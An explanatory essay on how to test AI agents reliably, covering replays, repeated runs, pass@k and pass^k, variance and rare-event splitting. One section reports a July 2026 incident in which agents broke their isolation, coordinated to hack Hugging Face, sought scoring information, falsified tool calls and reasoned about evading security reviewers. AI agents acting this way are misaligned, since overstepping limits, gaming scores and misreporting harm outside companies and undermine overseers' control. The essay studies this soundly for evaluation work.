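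Even with only one new reply per conversation, the results can give the wrong failure rate, because the old agent influenced which situations occurred. Suppose customers threaten to complain in 40% of conversations with the old agent, and the old agent responds to 30% of those threats with a forbidden refund. When the new model replies to the same recorded threats, it does so 20% of the time. The developer would predict that forbidden refunds will fall from 12% of all conversations to 8%. If the new model explains the rule more politely and provokes threats in 20% of conversations, the real rate is 4%. If it is ruder and provokes threats in 70%, the real rate is 14%, which is higher than the old agent's.

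The new model may also pick up the earlier model's writing style from the recorded messages, an effect Gonuguntla notes in models that take over a run. A normally formal model, for example, might continue in the old agent's chatty tone.

To test more than one reply, the developer can let a simulated customer take over where the recording stops. Like simulated drivers, the simulated customer may behave unrealistically, for example by being more patient than a real one. As a control, the developer can have the old model and the simulated customer continue from the same points. If the rate of forbidden refunds differs from the rate in the recordings, something about the simulation is wrong. Matching rates are encouraging but don't prove that the simulated customer would react realistically to the new model's different replies. The developer can find that out only after release, by comparing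 the simulation's predictions with new conversations.

### The Hugging Face incident

Real incidents are harder to repeat than tests because nobody set them up to be repeated. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

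According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, working from the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

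Most of the findings come from records, but OpenAI also ran some new experiments.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack (METR) | Transcripts, classified by a language model |
| Most agents that joined wanted information about how the test was scored (METR) | The reasoning of 100 agents, classified by a language model |
| Agents mainly used the message board for tasks that no model had solved (OpenAI) | The message board and results of many attempts at the tasks |
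| An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions (OpenAI) | A new run of the reviewer on old transcripts |
| The software and instructions used in OpenAI's products make such break-ins over 100 times rarer (OpenAI) | New runs of agents in a new test |

METR's report does not describe rerunning the agents. METR could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI kept the model's weights in restricted storage, so a later rerun is possible in principle.

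#### What the records can establish

The records are good evidence of what the agents did. They are weaker evidence of why, or of what would have happened otherwise.

For example, METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. A language model judged that 97 of them were interested in the scoring program and 21 in helping other agents (an agent could have more than one motive). METR did not have time to check these judgements closely. Even if they are right, an agent's stated reason may have little effect on its actions, as the experiments on blackmail suggested. A tester with access to the model could restore an agent to just before it joined, remove its belief that Hugging Face held information about the scoring, and count how often it still joined.

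OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence of a link, but agents may look for ways to cheat because their task is impossible, or they may work longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find the message board. OpenAI also reports that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Rerunning the test with solvable tasks and the same working time would help separate the two explanations.

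The number of impossible tasks is also unclear. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate 30% to 40%, which would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 went unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or agents solved some tasks in ways the developers had not intended. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers.

METR also believes that the agents achieved things together that even long-running agents probably could not have achieved alone. In some cases, the transcripts alone support this. For example, some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended. A lone agent could not have used that information. METR acknowledges that it is hard to know how difficult the other achievements were without further experiments.

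METR also automated most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts. This used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The analysis contained errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

#### What the new experiments add

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the software and written instructions from its coding product. Because OpenAI changed the setup and measured the result, this is better evidence of a cause than a count from old logs. But it changed the software and the instructions together, so the experiments don't show how much each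 contributed.

A rate per agent is also hard to apply to a large group. Suppose the new set-up lowers the chance that an agent breaks out from 10% to 0.1%. Among 10,000 agents, about ten would still break out, and one might be enough to let the rest out. To find out whether the group would still attack another company, testers would have to run a group.

OpenAI's experiment with the automatic reviewer has the same limitation as the recorded traffic. The reviewer is a second model that checks an agent's risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is a good test of whether the reviewer recognises such actions, because its output depends only on what is already in the transcript.

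The replay is weaker evidence that the reviewer would have stopped the attack. Once the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal that isn't in the transcript, and everything after that may change. The agent might give up, or it might look for an action that the reviewer allows. The second possibility is serious because METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks. To find out what would have happened, OpenAI would have to let the agents respond to the reviewer in an isolated copy of the environment.

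### What nobody can bring back

The incident can't be fully repeated because much of what it depended on no longer exists. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and cut off the agents' access. OpenAI rebuilt the systems that the agents had compromised and removed the service they had used to communicate. An agent that repeated its original actions today would therefore get different responses. The websites that the agents consulted may also have changed.

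Some of the evidence was already gone before the attack. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, and OpenAI erased that board's messages on July 6 when it replaced the service after a failure. METR therefore could not follow how the agents' cooperation developed from the first board to the second.

Parts of the transcripts are also missing or wrong. Some of the agents' containers were reset to an earlier state during the run, which erased the recent part of the agent's transcript and memory but left its messages on the message board. One agent later found messages it had written but could not remember. METR estimates that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

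At least 96 transcripts also contain tool calls that the agents falsified, so the recorded command or output is not the real one. METR noticed only small trials of this, but even those would disrupt a replay, because a tester who re-executed the recorded commands would run some that the agents never ran and miss some that they did.

#### The order of events among many agents

The order in which the agents acted is especially hard to reconstruct. Each transcript gives the order of one agent's actions but not their times. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, assuming that the steps in between were evenly spaced. To check the method, METR removed known times and estimated them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The check also over-represented busy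 stretches, which had many known times.

An error of 12 seconds is small enough for a timeline of the attack but too large for an exact replay, because the agents posted a message or file about every six seconds on average. If two agents acted within a few seconds of each other, the estimated times often don't show which acted first.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of actions. If two agents take three actions each, those actions can happen in 20 orders. With 50 actions each, there are about 10²⁹. Most of these orders lead to the same result, because the agents work on different things. The order matters when one agent reads a message just before or just after another replaces it, or when two agents change the same file.

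Early events can also have large effects. Some agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, but it attracted far fewer users. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. In a second run, the earlier board might have grown instead, or no board might have attracted enough agents for an attack.

#### A partial reconstruction

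OpenAI could still recreate the general situation in an isolated copy of the test, with a simulated Hugging Face, and see whether a new group of agents cooperates and attacks. It could then change one thing, such as replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones, and run the test again with more groups. Comparing the results could show what makes such attacks more likely, though it would not explain every decision in the July attack.

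METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training or whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to answer both questions and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Such experiments would also need many agents for each observation. The 700 agents that joined the attack had read one another's messages, so they are not 700 independent cases. The whole incident is one observation of whether a group turns to attacking an outside company, and each new group in a reconstruction would add one more.

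## How many repetitions are enough

Estimating how often an agent fails takes independent runs, because a hundred exact replays of one failed run still count as one observation. If 30 of 100 independent runs end in a forbidden refund, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 21% and 39%. Halving the width of that range takes 400 runs in total.

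### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe how an agent does over several attempts at the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) credits pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code and pass^k to *τ-bench*.

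To estimate them for one task, a tester runs the agent *m* times and counts the successes, *c*. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

The lamp-shop agent follows the refund rule in seven runs out of ten. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. In 119 of them, at least one run succeeds, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35 of them, all three runs succeed, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the success rate gives 0.7³, or 34%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky count raises the cube more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

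The right measure depends on how the results are used. A programmer who can test five versions of a repair and keep the one that works cares about pass@5. A shop that pays out refunds without checking them needs a high pass^k. If the agent follows the rule 70% of the time and a refused customer can start a new conversation, a customer who tries up to five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of getting the forbidden refund. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) warns that even rare failures can add up when people query a model repeatedly or agents retry.

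The two measures also distinguish agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time on every task, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt. Over four attempts, the first agent has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%, while the second stays at 50% on both.

### 60,000 attempts at coding tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated unchanged. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench coding test.

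The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier, since rounding still makes runs diverge. Three of the six combinations at temperature 0 had standard deviations above 1.5 points, and none varied less than the same model and scaffold at the model's usual temperature. A standard deviation calculated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so the small differences in standard deviation between combinations mean little.

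Small differences in wording can change the result. In one example at temperature 0, two runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second repaired the fault.

With the scaffold used in its training, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on the first attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 88% at least once and about 0.5% all five times. The tasks must therefore differ a lot in difficulty, with some that the model nearly always solves and many that it almost never solves.

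These results are a problem for anyone who compares agents after one run each. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two identical agents would then appear to be at least two points apart about 35% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for a reliable comparison:

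*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ*/*Δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a single score and *Δ* is the difference to detect. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *σ* is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, or 4,500 task attempts. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs.

The benchmark has since lost credibility as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of its problems in training and that many of the problems it audited had tests that reject correct repairs. The finding about variation still holds, because it concerns how much an agent's score changes on the same tasks, whatever they measure. But a different set of tasks might produce more or less variation, since an agent gets nearly the same result every time on a task it has memorised or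 one that no repair can pass.

Scores can vary much more between runs on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in 23 business applications, such as accounting and personnel software, and gave partial credit for each requirement met. On one personnel task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 in three runs. On an expenses task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

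Shi and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show typical swings. Across the benchmark, the four models tested this way scored about eight points higher on average when the best of three attempts was counted instead of a single attempt. Shi and colleagues also call this average best score "pass@k", although it is not the probability defined above. They suggest that Doubao got three equal scores because its failure was deterministic, but an agent that scored 0.10 in only two thirds of its runs would also get that score three times in a row about 30% of the time.

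They also rule out chance in the environment, because they reset the applications to the same state before each run. A reset removes leftover data, but page load times can still vary.

### More runs or more scenarios

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same 500 tasks every time, so their figures reflect only the chance variation between runs. A developer usually wants to know how an agent will do on other tasks of the same kind, and that estimate also varies with which tasks happen to be chosen.

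Suppose a tester picks *n* scenarios at random, runs the agent *r* times in each, and averages all the results. Scenario *i* has its own failure probability, *pᵢ*, and *μ* is the average of these probabilities over all the scenarios the tester could have picked. The failure rate observed in one scenario, *fᵢ*, misses *μ* by:

*fᵢ* − *μ* = (*fᵢ* − *pᵢ*) + (*pᵢ* − *μ*)

The luck of the runs, *fᵢ* − *pᵢ*, has a variance of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*r*. The luck of the draw, *pᵢ* − *μ*, has a variance that does not depend on *r*, called *B* here for "between scenarios". The two are uncorrelated, because the luck of the runs averages to zero in every scenario. Their variances therefore add up. If *W*, for "within a scenario", is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), the variance of the overall score is:

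Var(score) = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nr*)

More runs per scenario shrink only the term with *W*, while more scenarios shrink both terms.

Suppose the agent breaks the refund rule 10% of the time in half of refund conversations and 50% of the time in the other half. The average is 30%, *B* is 0.2², or 0.04, and *W* is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17.

| Scenarios | Runs in each | Total runs | Standard error |
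|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points |

With 20 scenarios, the standard error cannot fall below 4.5 points, however often the tester repeats them. Running 100 different scenarios once each gives a slightly more precise estimate than spreading 1,000 runs across 20 scenarios.

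New scenarios take work to write, so running each one only once is not always the best use of a budget. If a new scenario costs as much as *h* runs, about √(*hW*/*B*) runs per scenario gives the most precise result for a given budget. In this example, that is about nine runs if *h* is 20. The new scenarios also have to be really different from one another. If a tester generates 200 conversations from ten templates, and the failure rate depends mainly on the template, the precision is closer to that of ten scenarios than to that of 200.

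The same formula applies to the coding agents. For outcomes that are either success or failure, *B* + *W* equals *μ*(1 − *μ*), which is 0.226 for DeepSWE-preview's 34.4%. The ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so *W*/500 is about 0.015² and *W* is about 0.11. That leaves about 0.11 for *B*. When the benchmark score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general, its standard error is 2.1 points with one run, 1.6 with ten, and at least 1.5 however many runs are added. These figures understate the error, because the 500 tasks are not a random sample of programming work.

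Comparing two agents is easier if both face the same scenarios. A hard scenario then lowers both scores, so the shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between them, much as shared luck does with common random numbers. *B* then includes only how much that difference varies from scenario to scenario.

Some questions require repeating a scenario many times, regardless of how this affects the average. For example, a tester who forks a conversation into versions with and without the threat needs many runs of each to measure the threat's effect in that conversation. Estimating pass^5 also takes at least five runs of each task.

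### When no run has failed

Suppose a new version of the lamp-shop agent completes 300 independent conversations without issuing a forbidden refund. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *N* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, which gives:

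*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing so.

The bound holds only for independent runs, not for replays or forks that share the same random draws. The runs must also cover enough scenarios. Suppose the tester ran 30 scenarios ten times each without a failure, but the agent always fails with a few unusual kinds of customer and only with them. The repeats then add no information, and the tester can conclude only that such customers probably make up less than about 10% of the total.

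A single failure in the *N* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*N*, or 1.6% for 300 runs. If the tester then corrects the fault, the count starts again at zero, because the 299 good results came from the old version.

Confirming a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the gap between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. By the 3/*N* bound, confirming 99.9% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, and confirming 99.999% takes 300,000. Yet even very rare failures matter in widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day.

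When runs are limited, a tester who only wants to find failures can be more selective about which prompts to repeat. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks at how to choose among prompts that showed no failures in a quick first pass. Repeating the prompts that seem likely to fail should reveal more failures, but the failure rate in those extra runs overstates the rate in ordinary use.

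### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Snapshots can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often a rare failure happens. The method, called splitting, saves the runs that get closer to a failure and continues many copies of them. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) describes a simple version and uses it to estimate how often a wireless network fails and doesn't recover.

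Suppose a more careful lamp-shop agent issues a forbidden refund in about one conversation in 1,000. On the way there, the customer first threatens to complain, and the agent then promises an exception. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Start 1,000 conversations, and save a snapshot of each one at the moment the customer makes the threat. Suppose 100 get that far.
2. Start 1,000 forks from those 100 snapshots, choosing a snapshot at random each time. Save each fork in which the agent promises an exception. Suppose 100 do.
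3. Start another 1,000 forks from these new snapshots, and count the forbidden refunds. Suppose there are 100.

Each stage has an estimated probability of 0.1, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Sampling in stages can require far fewer runs. With *M* runs per stage and stage probabilities *pₖ*, López and Azarbahram approximate the squared relative error as the sum of (1 − *pₖ*)/(*pₖM*) over the stages. In this example, the sum is 3 × 0.009, or 0.027, so the relative error is about 16%. Ordinary sampling would need about 37,000 complete conversations for the same precision, compared with 1,000 conversations and 2,000 shorter forks when sampling in stages. The approximation ignores dependence between stages, so the true error may be larger.

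#### What splitting assumes

López and Azarbahram require a simulator that can stop a run and resume it from its current state, with new, independent chance events in each continuation. Any problem that can spoil a snapshot therefore applies here too. If the snapshot includes the positions of the random streams, the tester has to give every copy a new seed.

Copies of the same conversation share their earlier turns, even when they continue with new seeds. If nearly all the final failures come from two or three of the original 1,000 conversations, the result rests on very few independent cases, however many forks there were. It therefore helps to report how many different original conversations led to failures.

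The choice of stages affects how much computation the estimate takes. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that with too few stages, most runs end before they reach the failure, and with too many, the extra work becomes significant. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a stage probability of 0.1 as the standard choice in a closely related method. They calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 10 million ordinary samples but roughly 100,000 in stages. Testers who don't know the stage probabilities in advance can use the adaptive version described in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which sets each threshold based on the scores of the current samples.

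The stages also have to cover every route to the failure. Suppose the agent sometimes issues a forbidden refund to a calm customer who never makes a threat, in one conversation out of 2,000. The true failure rate is then 0.0015, but a tester who follows only the conversations with a threat will estimate 0.001. Treating any forbidden refund as having passed all the stages removes this bias. But 1,000 starting conversations still have a 61% chance of containing none of these refunds to calm customers, so the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally much too high. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes a similar problem in engineering, where samples get trapped near one kind of failure and the estimate is wrong.

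### Splitting with language models

Liu and colleagues applied a form of splitting to the text of a single answer. Their program starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished texts by how likely each seems to end in a rare harmful answer, then copies texts in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each text has a weight, and copying or dropping texts doesn't change a group's total weight. If a group with a weight of 0.01 has one text and the program replaces it with ten copies, each copy gets 0.001. At the end, the weights of the harmful answers add up to the estimated rate.

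This estimate is provably correct on average, whatever grouping rule is used. But a bad rule makes it noisier, and the difference was large in tests on a small model that writes children's stories. The task was to estimate how often the model would continue one opening with toxic text, and the rate was about 1.24 in 100,000.

| How the program grouped unfinished stories | Samples needed, compared with ordinary sampling |
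|---|---|
| The model's internal activations, then a toxicity rating | About half as many |
| A toxicity rating throughout | 2.6 times as many |
| At random | 5.6 times as many |

The toxicity rating does badly early in a story, probably because the first words of a story that will turn toxic look much like those of any other. The top row is the best of several variants, so a tester who has to choose the rule in advance may gain less. The reference rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million ordinary samples.

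Liu and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, so their rates describe variation within one scenario. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also covers variation between scenarios. It defines a distribution of prompts and estimates how often severe behaviour occurs across it, using only prompts and the model's responses.

Importance sampling, the reweighting method discussed earlier, is the main alternative to splitting. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes how to create unsafe versions of a model, sample harmful answers from them, and weight those answers to estimate how often the original model gives them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse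 if the unsafe model hardly ever fails in some of the ways the original does. Splitting needs no unsafe version and no token probabilities, so a tester could also use it with a hosted model.

These studies concern single answers. For agents that act over many steps, the method most similar to splitting is DIVERT, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) introduces for customer-service agents. DIVERT saves the full state of the agent and its environment at important points in a conversation. It then generates several alternative customer replies and continues from the saved point with the one least like the original. This avoids repeating the start of each conversation and may uncover failures that only unusual customers trigger. It does not estimate a failure rate, because its simulated customers give unusual replies far more often than real ones would.

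Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that a few sampled runs miss unlikely but dangerous actions. Their system, BOA, searches an agent's possible trajectories above a set minimum probability and reports the probability that the agent stays safe. The minimum keeps the search manageable, but BOA might miss a failure that can happen in thousands of ways, each too unlikely to be included.

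To try splitting on a complete agent, a tester could start with a failure common enough to count directly, such as the original lamp-shop agent's forbidden refunds, which occurred three times in ten runs. If the stage probabilities multiply to about 0.3, the snapshots and stages are probably sound for that kind of conversation. If they multiply to 0.1, the tester should check whether the stages miss a route to the failure or the snapshot leaves out part of the state before trusting the method with rarer failures.

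## Tests that the agent can memorise or recognise

More runs make an estimate more precise only if the agent stays the same from run to run. Premise 4 of the argument from repetition requires this, and also that the agent does not recognise the repetition. An agent that learns between runs violates this premise, and a perfectly repeatable test lets it learn things that are useless outside that test.

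### The Brute and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, almost every game started in the same state each time and responded to the same joystick movements in the same way, so an agent could find one good sequence of movements and repeat it without reacting to the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that deliberately memorises sequences of moves. It stores the sequences it has tried in a branching tree, together with the screens and points that followed. Since a sequence always has the same result, the Brute only has to try it once to know how many points it earns. It follows the best sequence so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one, and never learns to recognise an enemy or a wall.

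The researchers compared the Brute with two algorithms that learn to respond to the screen. DQN uses a neural network, and Sarsa(λ) uses a simpler formula with hand-designed features. Each trained on five games for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play. The Brute beat both on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* and lost to both on the other three. It did better in an earlier comparison with different rules, outscoring the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

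Machado and colleagues then added sticky actions. At every frame, there is a set probability that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of using the agent's new one. When this probability is 0.25, a new action takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

A player who watches the screen can easily correct for this, but an agent replaying a memorised route can't. If the route changes direction 50 times, the probability that every change takes effect on time is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million.

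| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11% and Sarsa(λ) at most 19%. The Brute now came last in the two games it had won.

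The Brute breaks premise 4 while it is learning, because every repetition changes it. Suppose a tester then freezes its best route and runs it 1,000 times in the original game. Premise 4 now holds, because the agent no longer changes and every run gives the same result. But the score still poorly predicts how the agent would perform in a game that differs by a single frame, so premise 5 fails.

Random starting points protect less against memorisation than sticky actions do. A common method was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start. This creates at most 31 openings, and the game is deterministic after that, so an agent could memorise a route for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule, and that the delay has no effect in *Freeway*.

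### Go-Explore and the use of saved states

A simulator that can return to an earlier state also helps agents learn. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past traps and fetch keys before earning many points, so an agent that begins with random moves rarely learns what to do. In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced a method from Uber AI Labs that averaged 469,209 points, compared with 11,347 for the best earlier learning algorithm.

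Go-Explore first builds an archive of the situations it has reached. The simplest version shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels and treats screens that then look identical as the same situation. The program picks a situation from the archive, restores the emulator to that point, makes random moves, and saves any new situations, so it never has to repeat a difficult route to get back to a promising place. Loading saved states let it solve the first level 45 times faster than replaying the moves would have.

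The result, like the Brute's, is a sequence of moves that works only if the game repeats exactly. In a second phase, a neural network learns from several such sequences. It starts near the end of a sequence, and once it succeeds often enough from there, it starts a little earlier, until it can play the whole route. This also requires restoring saved states. In this phase the game varies a little, so the network has to learn to react to the screen.

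Within a day of the announcement, Irpan (2018) objected in a blog post to the comparison between Go-Explore and rival algorithms. The rivals had been tested with sticky actions, while Go-Explore had been tested with only a random delay at the start. Its training also depended on restored states or exact repetition, which the rivals had not used. He was less troubled that the highest scores relied on extra information about the game, such as the player's position and the number of keys held. Without this information, the average score was 35,410.

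Irpan worried that a solution found in a test without randomness might be the wrong one to make robust. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny one is better. If wind cuts the chance of a hit to 20% for the tiny bullseye and 90% for the wide one, the tiny one averages 20 points per shot and the wide one 45. A program that had already settled on the tiny bullseye would then be trying to get better at hitting the wrong target.

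Lehman and colleagues answered the first objection with new tests. Without retraining, the two versions averaged 19,540 and 72,543 points under sticky actions, both still above the earlier record. After retraining with sticky actions in the second phase, the version with extra information averaged 281,264 points and the one without it averaged 33,836. The finished players had therefore learned more than a fixed path.

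The two sides partly agreed on the second objection. Lehman and colleagues argued that many real problems come with a simulator, and that someone who needs a reliable rescue robot should not care whether its training began in a deterministic simulator. They accepted that an agent learning directly in the real world must cope with chance from the start, and they proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases.

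*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) later tested a version that plays its way back to earlier situations instead of restoring them. With extra information about the game, it averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 1,731,645 for the version that restores states. Both are far above the average human score of 4,753. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much restoring helped.

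The same paper offers limited support for Irpan's worry about bad plans. The final network scored lower than the exploration phase in three of 11 games and higher in seven. The largest drop was in *Gravitar*, from 13,385 to 7,588. Some of the discovered routes may have relied on moves that sticky actions spoil, or the network may have learned them badly.

Restoring states was a reasonable way to find a solution to *Montezuma's Revenge*, as long as the trained agent was then tested with randomness, but it did not allow a fair test of whether Go-Explore could learn the game under the same conditions as competing algorithms.

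### Should a test world be deterministic?

Ding and Wang (2026), two researchers at the e-commerce company Alibaba, argue in *Grounded Scaling* that agents need deterministic environments. Their main example is an agent that buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. The environment can respond wrongly at any step, for example because a stock list is out of date. If it independently responds correctly at each step with probability *δ*, an agent that makes no mistakes completes the purchase with probability *δ*⁶, which is 53% if *δ* is 0.9 and 26% if it is 0.8.

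The calculation assumes the agent never retries. If it notices each wrong response and retries once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole purchase 94%. Ding and Wang reply that time and cost limit retries, and that an agent often can't tell that a plausible response is wrong.

A bigger problem with applying the argument to tests is that *δ* measures correctness, not repeatability. Ding and Wang acknowledge that an environment that always returns the same wrong answer has a *δ* of zero. Their formula therefore supports making environments accurate. They are also mainly concerned with commercial platforms that agents use after release.

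The formula is a reason to include errors in test worlds. An agent that always succeeds in a flawless simulated shop might succeed in only 53% of purchases on a real platform, and a tester who had never simulated a wrong response would not expect the drop.

Ding and Wang also propose an experiment that would replace some of the responses in *τ-bench* with plausible wrong ones, such as a price that is 5% too high. The seed for these errors would depend on the task, the attempt and the error rate, so other researchers could recreate every error exactly. They have only sketched the experiment, but the design shows that a test can contain random events and still be repeatable.

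Results like the Brute's support injecting variation into tests, because a small disturbance separated an agent that had learned a path from agents that had learned a policy, a rule for choosing actions in whatever situation arises. But a large drop in score does not prove that an agent has memorised anything. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested BYOL-Explore, a learner rewarded for finding events it can't yet predict. With no other reward, it stopped discovering new rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* almost at once when the researchers added sticky actions. Random events never become predictable, so they can distract such a learner indefinitely. A modified version explored most of the rooms with or without sticky actions, though the experiment used only three seeds.

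The variation also has to suit the task. In the game *Q\*bert*, one wrong jump can send the player off a pyramid, so replacing some actions with random ones would kill even a careful player. Sticky actions usually leave time to cancel a move before the player reaches the edge. In the lamp shop, a sticky action would repeat the last tool call and might pay a refund twice. An agent that handled this badly might still do well in a real shop, so it would be more useful to change the customer's name, the product and the wording of the complaint.

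### Fixed seeds for diagnosis, fresh seeds for scoring

Investigating a failure and scoring an agent require different things from a test. A tester can often meet both needs by keeping the seed fixed for the investigation and drawing new seeds for scoring. If the tester records the new seeds, they can also investigate any scored run that fails.

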